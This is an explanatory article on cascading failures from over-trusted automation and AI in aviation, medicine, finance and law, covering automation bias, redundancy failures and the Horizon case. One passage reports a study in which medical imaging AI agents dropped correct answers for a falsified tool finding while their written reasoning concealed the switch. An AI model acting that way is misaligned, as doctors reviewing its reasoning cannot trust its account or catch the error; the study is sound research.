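# Cascading failures from over-trusted automation and AI in aviation, medicine, finance and legal practice

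## What counts as a cascading failure from over-trusted automation?

A cascading failure from over-trusted automation is a chain of events in which an automated system makes an error, a person or institution acts on it without an effective check, and later steps increase the harm because they rely on that error. Such cascades have occurred in aviation, medicine, finance and legal practice. Many of the systems involved had worked well for years, which is partly why people stopped checking them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a simple case from shipping. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

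### The basic terms

Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens sorts automation by what it does for a person: filtering information, diagnosing a situation, advising what to do, or carrying out the action, as autopilots and electric can openers do. Decision support covers the first three groups, in which software recommends, ranks, warns or drafts while a person formally decides. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that generates answers word by word, as chatbots do. LLMs sometimes produce hallucinations, meaning output that is fluent but false, such as a citation to a case that does not exist.

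Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. It leads to commission errors, which are actions taken on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, which are failures to act because the machine gave no warning. Omission errors are harder to notice because nothing happens. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how they arise when officials use AI to review safety documents. The reviewer takes the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no problem, when the system may just be unable to detect it.

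Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. It overlaps with automation bias, and writers often confuse the two. Wickens distinguishes a complacent operator, who stops watching the process and so misses the failure, from a biased one, who follows the machine's advice without looking at the data behind it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for the operator's attention.

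People can also trust a machine too little. In a 1997 paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", and they name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Appropriate reliance, which lies between the two, means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adds that this takes ability as well as disposition, because the person has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

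The word "over-trusted" blurs the difference between trust, which Lee and See treat as an attitude, and reliance, which they treat as a behaviour. Wickens reports that the two are positively but often weakly correlated. People use systems they distrust when the workload or a supervisor leaves them no choice, and they ignore systems they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves. It is therefore safer to judge over-trust by conduct. The word can then also apply to institutions such as hospitals and courts, which don't have attitudes but do follow procedures.

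### Four links, and a wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a six-year-old boy weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms). The clinic's scale sends the number 44 to his record, and the prescribing program treats it as kilograms. The drug he needs is dosed at 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the initial error is a proposed dose of 660 milligrams instead of 300.

The doctor signs the order. This is the second link, acceptance, and it is a commission error. The order then goes to the pharmacy, where another program compares the dose with the weight on file, finds that they agree and raises no alert. A nurse gives what the label prescribes, and the order repeats the next morning. This is the third link, transfer, and it gives the number more authority. The 660 starts as a suggestion on the doctor's screen, becomes a doctor's order in the pharmacy, and reaches the ward as a doctor's order that a pharmacy has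 checked. The pharmacy's check added little protection because it used the same wrong weight, an example of what engineers call common-cause failure. On the second afternoon the boy is hard to wake, and somebody finally weighs him again. The fourth link is failed or late recovery, and in this case the error is found only after two doses.

If the pharmacist had looked at the boy's age and phoned the doctor within five minutes, there would have been a commission error but no cascade. Most errors probably end that way. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook cite a 1947 study by Fitts and Jones of military crashes that investigators had blamed on pilot error. The study found that cockpit layout led pilots to misread instruments and operate the wrong controls fairly often. The pilots usually caught these slips in time, and a slip led to disaster mostly when it coincided with something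 else. Woods and Cook conclude that an accident in a complex system requires several small failures, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Preventing or correcting any one of them can therefore stop a cascade.

### Where the trust lies

The doctor in the example is an operator, the person who uses the output. People who never meet the patient can also trust automation too much. A designer, or the official who certifies a design, may let one input control an action without asking what happens if that input is wrong. An institution may treat a record as verified because a computer produced it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the subject similarly, into user, technical design and organisation, though its chapter on design is mainly about interfaces that mislead the user.

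The distinction matters most when the operator seems the obvious one to blame. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) stresses that neither pilots nor airlines knew the software existed. At least until the first crash, it makes little sense to accuse pilots of trusting it too much, because the trust was the manufacturer's. Kahn and colleagues cite the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard.

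An institution can over-trust automation even when the people using it object, as the British Post Office did. A faulty accounting system, which involved no AI, reported money missing from local branches, and 736 sub-postmasters were then wrongfully prosecuted. Many of the people using the system insisted that the figures were wrong, but managers and prosecutors believed the system and, as Kahn and colleagues put it, preferred the unlikely theory that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

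Institutions also shape how much their operators trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile-defence systems with very similar functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and trained its crews largely by rote drill. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that left the decision to a human operator, who confirmed the shot. The Navy taught AEGIS crews that the equipment might be wrong and that they were responsible. But teaching people to trust machines less is not a complete answer. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, under great stress, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft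 climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending.

Parasuraman and Riley use the term automation "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in charge of it. They argue that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse.

### When over-trust is a cause

Showing that a person followed a machine's error and harm resulted is not enough to call over-trust a cause. One also has to ask whether contrary evidence was available to that person, whether there was time to use it, and whether an ordinary member of the profession would have looked at it. If any answer is no, something else probably explains the harm, and the same questions are worth asking about the designer or the institution.

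In the invented case, the boy was in the room, a second weighing would have taken a minute, and an ordinary doctor who saw "44 kg" beside the age of six would have stopped. If the screen showed only the final dose, it is less certain that an ordinary doctor would have stopped, and attention shifts to whoever designed the screen. The pilots of the first MAX to crash fail the first condition because they lacked the information they needed to understand what the aircraft was doing. The Army warned in its own guidance that Patriot crews would have very little time once the system had classed a target as a ballistic missile. This weakens the case against the crews and strengthens the case against the choice of default mode. The Post Office meets all three conditions. It had the sub-postmasters' denials and years to examine them, and an ordinary prosecutor would have wondered why so many of them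 had apparently begun to steal.

The first question has a mathematical counterpart. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the standard definition of appropriate reliance because it grades each decision by an answer that the person did not have. They start from cases of disagreement:

reliance level = Pr(the person follows the AI, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

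The appropriate level of reliance on automation is that of a rational decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. A person over-relies if they rely on it more than this and under-relies if they rely on it less.

Suppose a program and a doctor disagree in ten cases, the program is right in nine, and nothing on the screen or in the patient distinguishes the tenth. The best policy is to follow the program every time and be wrong once. The standard definition counts that one acceptance as over-reliance, but Guo and colleagues' definition does not, because no one could have identified the case. If the tenth case did carry a sign, such as an implausible weight, the best policy would be to follow the program only in the other nine. A doctor who also follows it nine times, but rejects a good recommendation and accepts the bad one, has the right level of reliance and still makes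 two mistakes. Guo and colleagues count this loss separately, as a failure to discriminate between cases.

This measure works well in experiments but is harder to apply to accidents. It requires many decisions and a record of what the person thought before the advice arrived. An accident offers a single decision, and the person may not have formed a judgement before seeing the advice. Stein worries that this is what happens in AI-assisted review, with reviewers seeing the machine's output before they have formed a view. Investigators can still apply the principle that people should be judged by what they could have known.

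### The trouble with hindsight

Investigators find that principle hard to follow because they know the outcome. Woods and Cook describe experiments on this effect, called hindsight bias, that Fischhoff began in the 1970s. Participants read about an event, and some of them also learned an outcome. Those who had learned one rated it as more likely than the others did, although the experimenters had told them to ignore it. Warning people about the effect did not remove it. People overestimated what they would have known in advance and what others had known, and they misremembered what they themselves had known.

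A related effect, outcome bias, influences how people assign blame. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anaesthesiologists to judge the care in cases where the facts were identical and only the outcome differed. They consistently rated the care as substandard when the patient came to harm and as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Expert witnesses and accident boards also assess their own fields, so this bias is a serious problem when they judge what an ordinary professional would have done.

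Some critics would go further and drop terms such as "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of that word in safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor design. It also reports that Britain's rail accident investigators, looking back to 2005, found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of accidents and incidents involving track workers. Aerossurance allows that such a frequent finding could reflect either a real pattern or a convenient label. Dekker (2002) instead advises investigators to reconstruct how people's actions and assessments made sense to them at the time.

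Woods and Cook do not take this objection to its extreme, which would rule out every finding of over-trust because nearly everything people do makes sense to them as they do it. They want an investigation to start with "human error" rather than end with it. A finding of over-trust can stand if it rests on evidence that does not depend on the outcome, such as what colleagues did with the same screen on uneventful days, or how other professionals judge the decision without knowing what happened next.

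### Fixed rules and fluent text

People contribute to these failures in much the same way whether the system is an autopilot or a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses one definition of automation bias for old and new systems. It cites studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, with no AI involved, in which people overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. It also cites evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a figure from a cockpit simulator does not carry over to a law office.

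LLMs fail differently from most older automation, which follows fixed rules. Under fixed rules, the same input gives the same output, so engineers who know the input can usually reproduce the fault. An LLM may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and it may be right about one case and invent the next. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that fabricated content comes in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, and that a tool which will attempt any task can seem competent at all of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias among US military cadets and the public, likewise describes present AI errors as often plausible but false, whereas an obvious failure would put people on guard.

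This changes where a reader has to look for contrary evidence. A weight of 44 kilograms for a small boy looks odd, but an invented court case may not, and a reader has to look outside the text to find that it does not exist. A lawyer with a legal database can check quickly, which makes failing to do so harder to excuse.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to count such failures. They had three LLMs go through 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database and label the ones in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The yearly number of these cases rose as AI spread, and their share of all incidents did not fall over the decade from 2015. Since the database holds only reported incidents, the rise reflects how many cases come to light more than how often any given user is careless.

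The way errors pass from one step to the next may be changing more than the errors themselves. When companies use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, in their business processes, a wrong judgement can carry over into execution, evaluation and replanning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives this as a reason for having several agents audit one another's work. Agents can also make the old errors. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, researchers let AI agents commit to an answer and then gave them a false finding from a software tool. Some agents abandoned a correct answer for the false one, which is a commission error made without human involvement. Models that were more accurate unaided did this less often. The agents' written reasoning did not disclose the change, so a doctor reading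 it afterwards could not have told that the agent's first answer was correct.

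## Why do trained professionals stop checking a machine?

Professionals stop checking a machine mainly because it is usually right and they have other work to do. Psychologists have proposed more specific mechanisms: attention moves to tasks that seem more pressing, a steady record makes monitoring feel pointless, rare errors are hard to spot, every check takes effort, and people feel that part of the responsibility lies with the machine. The evidence is better for some of these than for others, and much of it comes from flight simulator studies in the 1990s.

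### A fire that only the computer reported

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights during which the automation sometimes missed a problem or reported a false one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known trial, on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Many later recalled seeing another sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none.

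The trial shows that experienced people will act on a single false message, but not how they would have behaved without the automation. Shutting down a healthy engine may also have seemed less dangerous than flying on with a burning one.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka provided the missing comparison, using students instead of pilots. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

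| Average result per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided group caught nearly all of the events these students missed, so inattention alone does not explain the misses. The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

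Even so, the aid improved the total score. People using it gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. That is a net gain if every event matters equally, but a net loss if a mistake on one of the twelve does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88.

Skitka also asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and dismiss it. She gave 200 more students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant, in which a computer and the gauges disagreed. The students saw both readings and were told how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average choices were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. As a group, the students did not favour the computer when shown both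 readings, so those at the simulator had probably not looked at the other evidence.

In the nuclear scenario, students tended to side with whichever source indicated that the reactor should be shut down, whether it was the computer or the gauges. A preference for action over inaction may therefore also have made the pilots more likely to act on the false fire warning, and it might have had the same effect if the warning had come from a bell with no computer behind it.

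### Other tasks and a steady record

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed that whether people keep checking a machine depends heavily on what else they have to do. Forty people took part in two experiments on a desktop flight simulation. In the main experiment, they steered and managed the fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system caught a constant 87.5% of faults for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

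Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults that the system missed, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the other experiment, people who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all the faults, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

Some of the participants with constant automation in this experiment had a system that missed nearly half of all faults. Its consistency seems to have made them less watchful anyway, so people can evidently get used to a mediocre machine. The experiment is often cited as proof that excellent automation makes people careless, but quality seems to have been only part of the cause.

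Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review draws on such results to build a general account centred on attention. A person's readiness to neglect checking a machine depends on the machine's reliability and consistency, and on the person's attitude to automation. The person then neglects the checks when other tasks compete for attention. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person concludes that the checks were unnecessary and makes fewer of them. Noticing a failure reverses this, at least for a time. The account covers both omission and commission errors, because both can start with information that the person did not look at. Parasuraman and Manzey find these effects in experts as well as novices and report that practice alone does not remove them.

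Under this theory, looking at contrary evidence without taking it in also counts as inattention. The pilots who remembered signs of fire that never appeared may be an example. This makes the theory harder to test. An eye-tracker can show whether a pilot looked at a gauge, but if both looking and not looking can count as inattention, the recording can do little to confirm or refute the theory.

More recent work suggests that competing tasks are only part of the problem. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It draws on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task. Total mental load matters more, particularly how hard it is to verify that the machine is right. Romeo and Conti add professional experience and knowledge of AI as influences.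 Their review is less useful for separating the mechanisms, because it treats complacency and automation bias as interchangeable. It also can't show how common the bias is, because it selected studies that were already about automation bias or over-reliance.

Checking is also harder when errors are rare. Research on vigilance has long found that attention declines quickly during a monotonous watch, often even in people who want to do well. A doctor who signs 30 orders a day, with a program that errs once in 1,000 orders, would meet an error about once every 33 working days and have little chance to learn what errors look like. Errors were much more common in the classic experiments. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and even the better system in the 1993 study missed one fault in eight. We can't tell from these experiments whether professionals do worse than the students did because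 their machines fail so seldom, or better because they know the work.

### What a check costs

On a rival view, over-reliance is often a sensible choice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises Vasconcelos and colleagues' version, in which people weigh the time and effort of verifying an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one, and a rational user does not verify when the time and effort outweigh the risk.

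*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) puts the argument into a formula. Let γ be the reward for a right decision, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the effort of working out the case oneself. A rational person who trusts the AI accepts its advice when

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β)

Because effort is always a burden, the last term lowers the standard the AI has to meet. People may therefore accept its advice even when they know their own judgement would be better. On this view, people can over-rely on the machine without being biased or holding a mistaken belief about it.

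The person who spends time checking may not be the one who suffers from an error. Suppose a program proposes drug doses and is wrong once in 1,000 orders. A doctor can check an order in one minute, and for now assume a check always reveals a wrong dose. If a wrong dose gets through, the doctor loses 300 minutes to explanations and paperwork. The loss to everyone in the chain, including the patient, is equivalent to 6,000 minutes. Measuring harm to a patient in minutes is crude, but it keeps everything in one unit.

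- Cost of checking one order: 1 minute
- Doctor's expected loss from not checking: 0.001 × 300 = 0.3 minutes
- Whole chain's expected loss from not checking: 0.001 × 6,000 = 6 minutes

The doctor gains 0.7 minutes per order by skipping the check, but the chain as a whole loses 5 minutes. Over 1,000 orders, the checks would take nearly 17 hours and prevent a loss of 100 hours. The formula gives the same answer. The program is right with probability 0.999, which is above the doctor's threshold for accepting its advice (1 − 1/300, or about 0.9967) but below the chain's (1 − 1/6,000, or about 0.9998).

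Better software can open this gap. If the program erred once in 200 orders, a doctor who didn't check would personally lose an average of 1.5 minutes per order, so checking would save the doctor time. At one error in 1,000 it no longer does, although the chain as a whole still benefits from the checks until errors become rarer than one in 6,000. A doctor who diligently checked a poor program can therefore stop checking when it improves, without having become lazier, and an institution that looks only at the better error rate may not notice that it has lost its safeguard.

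The calculation also depends on how often checks catch errors. If tired doctors catch only one wrong dose in ten, each one-minute check saves the chain just 0.6 minutes. Ordering more such checks would waste time, and the institution would do better to make them easier or more effective.

### Does the rational view fit the evidence?

Moray and Inagaki argue that operators count as complacent only if they check a machine less often than an ideal monitor would. An ideal monitor may not check often if a system rarely fails, so a poor detection rate doesn't prove poor monitoring.

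*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compares it with how people behaved in an earlier experiment. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which is evidence against a purely rational explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because the model's penalties may not match the participants' own priorities. For example, someone who cared more about steering than about the gauges would look inefficient by the model's standard.

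*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that varied both the effort and the reward. The researchers recruited 2,784 people through an online work platform. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure attributed to an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand to control the errors.

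Half of the participants had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure. As the effort account predicts, they rejected fewer. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was no lower than the other group's (68% against 66%). This pattern might still be dangerous in a hospital, where accepting a wrong dose can do far more harm than questioning a right one.

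Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate tenth. Contrary to what the rational view predicts, the bonus made no meaningful difference, though it may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. Participants who first saw three wrong suggestions were also not noticeably warier than those who first saw three right ones. This is some evidence against any theory in which people adjust their checking to the machine's record, although ten tables may be too few for such an adjustment to show.

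Some errors got through because participants could not recognise them. Participants caught 82% of the spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to detect. Most of those who missed these errors may well have checked and still seen nothing wrong.

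Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment when discussing automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The experiment is good evidence that added effort changes what people accept, but it can't show whether AI suggestions made them worse at the task, because every participant received suggestions. Beck and colleagues also found that people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, though they measured those attitudes in fewer than half of the participants and did not vary them. Something else about these people could therefore explain the difference.

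Findings from crowdworkers also may not apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work that resembled their own, and these included all four that found no bias. Crowdworkers who are paid by the task have reason to hurry, so some of the bias in these experiments may be due to haste.

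That partly supports the rational view, since people with more at stake seem to check more. It doesn't explain the behaviour of the pilots, who were experts at a familiar task and had five other indicators to look at. The two accounts are probably compatible. Attention is limited, so watching one gauge leaves less for everything else. But few people weigh that trade-off each time they decide where to look. They follow habits that suited the machine's past behaviour, and the habits persist when the machine or the stakes change.

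### Who seems to be responsible

People may come to see a machine that monitors the gauges as responsible for them. Among the students who had Skitka's aid, those who said it let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations are fairly strong for this sort of study, but they rest on only 39 people.

Mosier and colleagues tested the idea more directly by making some of their pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, whichever group they were in. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which reports parallel experiments on students and commercial pilots, also found that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors.

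A sense of responsibility may not cause people to check. Careful people may be more likely both to check and to feel responsible, and having just checked everything may lead a pilot to report feeling accountable. Of the five mechanisms, shared responsibility has the weakest support as a cause. Employers should not assume that telling staff they are accountable will be enough to make them check.

### Does fluent language make it worse?

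Many writers suppose that people are less likely to check an LLM's answers because they read so well. This is plausible, since a spelling mistake or a clumsy sentence can prompt a second look, and LLMs make few of either. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that LLMs present false content in the same confident prose as true content, but this describes the output and doesn't show how readers respond to it.

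The closest experiments concern explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes one that separated the effects of three features of LLM answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the LLM cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's warmth affects checking, cites two similar earlier results. In one, people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. In the other, people who answered medical questions with access to an AI checked facts significantly less often and did worse.

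None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluency, because an explanation adds reasons and length as well as smooth wording, and any of these could persuade a reader. A direct test would give people the same claims, with the same errors, in polished and in awkward prose, and count how often they checked. The findings on sources and inconsistencies fit at least as well with the explanation that people check less when checking takes more effort, since a source gives the reader somewhere to look and a reader can notice a contradiction without looking anything up.

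People do not always trust fluent systems too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams who answered quiz questions with AI help. The teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and they gave up a correct answer because of AI advice in only 1.7% of the cases where they already had one. But when the AI systems all gave the same wrong answer, the teams gave up their correct answers more than 10% of the time.

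## Why do second checks fail to catch the error?

Second checks usually fail because whatever misled the first checker also misleads the next. Hospitals, airlines and courts have several people look at the same decision, since any one of them may be tired or in a hurry. This protects well against individual lapses but poorly against an error in something they all rely on, such as an automated system.

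### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of n checkers misses an error with probability m, and that one person's lapse does not make another's more likely. The error gets past all of them with probability

m^n

Three checkers who each miss one error in ten let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one error in 1,000. Now suppose that on a share b of occasions they all defer to the same source, which contains the error. Nobody catches it on those occasions, so the probability that it survives becomes

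b + (1 − b)m^n

If b is 0.2, this comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.201. The error is now about 200 times as likely to survive.

| Number of checkers | Error survives if they are independent | Error survives if they all defer on 20% of occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.2008 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.2001 |

Out of every 1,000 errors, a fourth checker would stop less than one more, while halving how often all three existing checkers defer would stop about 100 more. An institution that responds to an accident by requiring another signature may therefore gain very little.

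The institution may also misjudge how safe it is. If it tests these three checkers one at a time, it will find that each misses 28% of errors. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that about 2% of errors get past everyone, when the true figure is 20%. To discover this, the institution would have to plant errors and count how often all three checkers miss the same one.

Checkers can fail together even if they never defer to anything, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. For example, Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes but only 31% of errors about the reporting rules. If half of all errors were of each kind and three such people checked them separately, about 17% of errors would get past all three, and nearly all of those would be errors about the rules. Cubing the average miss rate of 43.5% would give only about 8%, because it ignores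 the difference between the two kinds of error. One checker who knew the rules would probably help more than several others who didn't.

### How checkers come to share an error

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that losing one would not leave the pilots without controls. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the damage disabled all three. A faulty sensor can have a similar effect if several aircraft systems use its readings.

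A second check most obviously loses its independence when it uses the same data as the first. A different pharmacy program would not have caught the six-year-old boy's wrong dose unless it also had a different source for his weight. Even separate data may not be enough when the checkers are AI systems. Neural networks trained separately for the same image-recognition task can still make some of the same mistakes. Giving them different sensors reduces these shared mistakes more than changing their training does, but does not eliminate them.

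A checker who sees the first answer before forming a view is less independent. A pharmacist who reads "660 mg, approved" has to find a reason to disagree. If the pharmacist instead works out the dose from the patient's weight before opening the order, they only have to notice whether the two numbers differ. This takes longer, so a busy pharmacy has a reason to avoid it.

Each checker may also assume that someone else has checked or will check. A doctor may sign an order quickly because the pharmacy will check it, and the pharmacist may fill it quickly because a doctor has signed it. Each shortcut would be reasonable if the other person were careful. In the formula, m then rises as the institution adds checkers, instead of staying fixed for each person.

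Finally, the next person to see an error may not be able to tell where it came from. The boy's dose reached the nurse as a doctor's order, and a judge who signs an order drafted by one side's lawyer may not know that a chatbot supplied the citations.

### Two people watching one machine

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), compared two-person crews with people working alone to test whether a partner also protects against automation bias. The crews were just as likely to miss events the automation failed to announce and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them.

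Skitka's earlier experiment with students gives a rough idea of what an independent partner could have added. The students worked alone and missed about 41% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people each missed that many independently, they would both miss the same event only about 17% of the time.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tested crews of professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) and found that the bias persisted. Pilots again remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had not shown, even with a colleague now beside them.

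In the 2000 study, teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a trained person can question a message but has nothing to prompt them when the automation stays silent. Among the professional crews, neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation made a difference.

The crew studies leave open why the second person added so little. Both crew members look at the same displays, so the same false message can mislead both. Each may also leave the checking to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this possibility by giving 36 people three tasks modelled on chemical plant control room work. One task was to monitor and cross-check a highly reliable automated process. Some participants were solely responsible for this task, and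 others shared it.

A similar experiment with 46 people added a third group, who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their individual performance. Participants who shared the monitoring without expecting this feedback cross-checked the automation significantly less than the other two groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments. Participants who shared the task without expecting individual feedback again made fewer cross-checks and found fewer failures than people who worked alone.

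If two people's lapses are independent, loafing has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of the second person. If someone working alone misses 10% of failures, a pair still does better as long as each partner misses less than about 32%. But lapses often coincide. An emergency or a busy period can draw both people away from the same gauge, so nobody is watching it when a check is most needed.

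The effect of individual feedback supports accountability more strongly than the studies of single pilots in the previous section did. But the participants in these experiments did a simulated task for a short time. A pilot who has flown with the same colleague for years may check more carefully, or may have learned to rely on that colleague.

### The Horizon case

The British Post Office case involved all of these problems and lasted for years. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most Post Office branches. From 1999 the Post Office connected the branches to Horizon, a conventional accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Faults sometimes made this figure too high, so a branch that had lost nothing appeared to be short of money. The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for such shortfalls, and many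 covered them from their own savings.

A sub-postmaster who disputed the figure could call a helpline. Many later testified that its staff had told them nobody else was having the problem, which left each caller feeling like an exception. Similar complaints from hundreds of people who have never met are much stronger evidence of a computer error than one unexplained shortfall, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see those complaints together.

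Auditors visited branches and counted the cash, but their check was not independent because they compared the count with Horizon's figure for the expected cash. If that figure was too high, even a careful count would confirm a false shortfall.

In England and Wales, the Post Office investigated and prosecuted most of the cases itself, so the supposed victim of the theft also decided whether the evidence justified a charge. A separate prosecuting authority might have questioned the evidence more closely, although other bodies that brought some of the cases relied on the same system.

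The accusation then led to evidence that seemed to support it. Some sub-postmasters had signed accounts they knew did not balance, because otherwise they could not keep trading. Prosecutors charged them with false accounting, and many pleaded guilty in the hope of avoiding a theft conviction or prison. These pleas resulted from the same wrong number as the accusation, so they did not independently confirm it, even though a guilty plea looks like confirmation from the person who knows best what happened.

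Published totals differ because they count different sets of cases. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) reports more than 700 prosecutions, close to the 736 given earlier. These figures largely reflect cases that the Post Office brought itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 if cases brought by other prosecutors are included. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law.

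The statute did not cover people prosecuted by the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles state benefits. The department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over alleged benefits fraud, with support from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of those cases has been slow.

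Recovery has also been slow for those already cleared. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes jail terms, bankruptcies and family breakdowns, followed by an adversarial claims process. Legal costs and payments to the companies that funded the litigation used up much of some settlements.

### Trust and concealment

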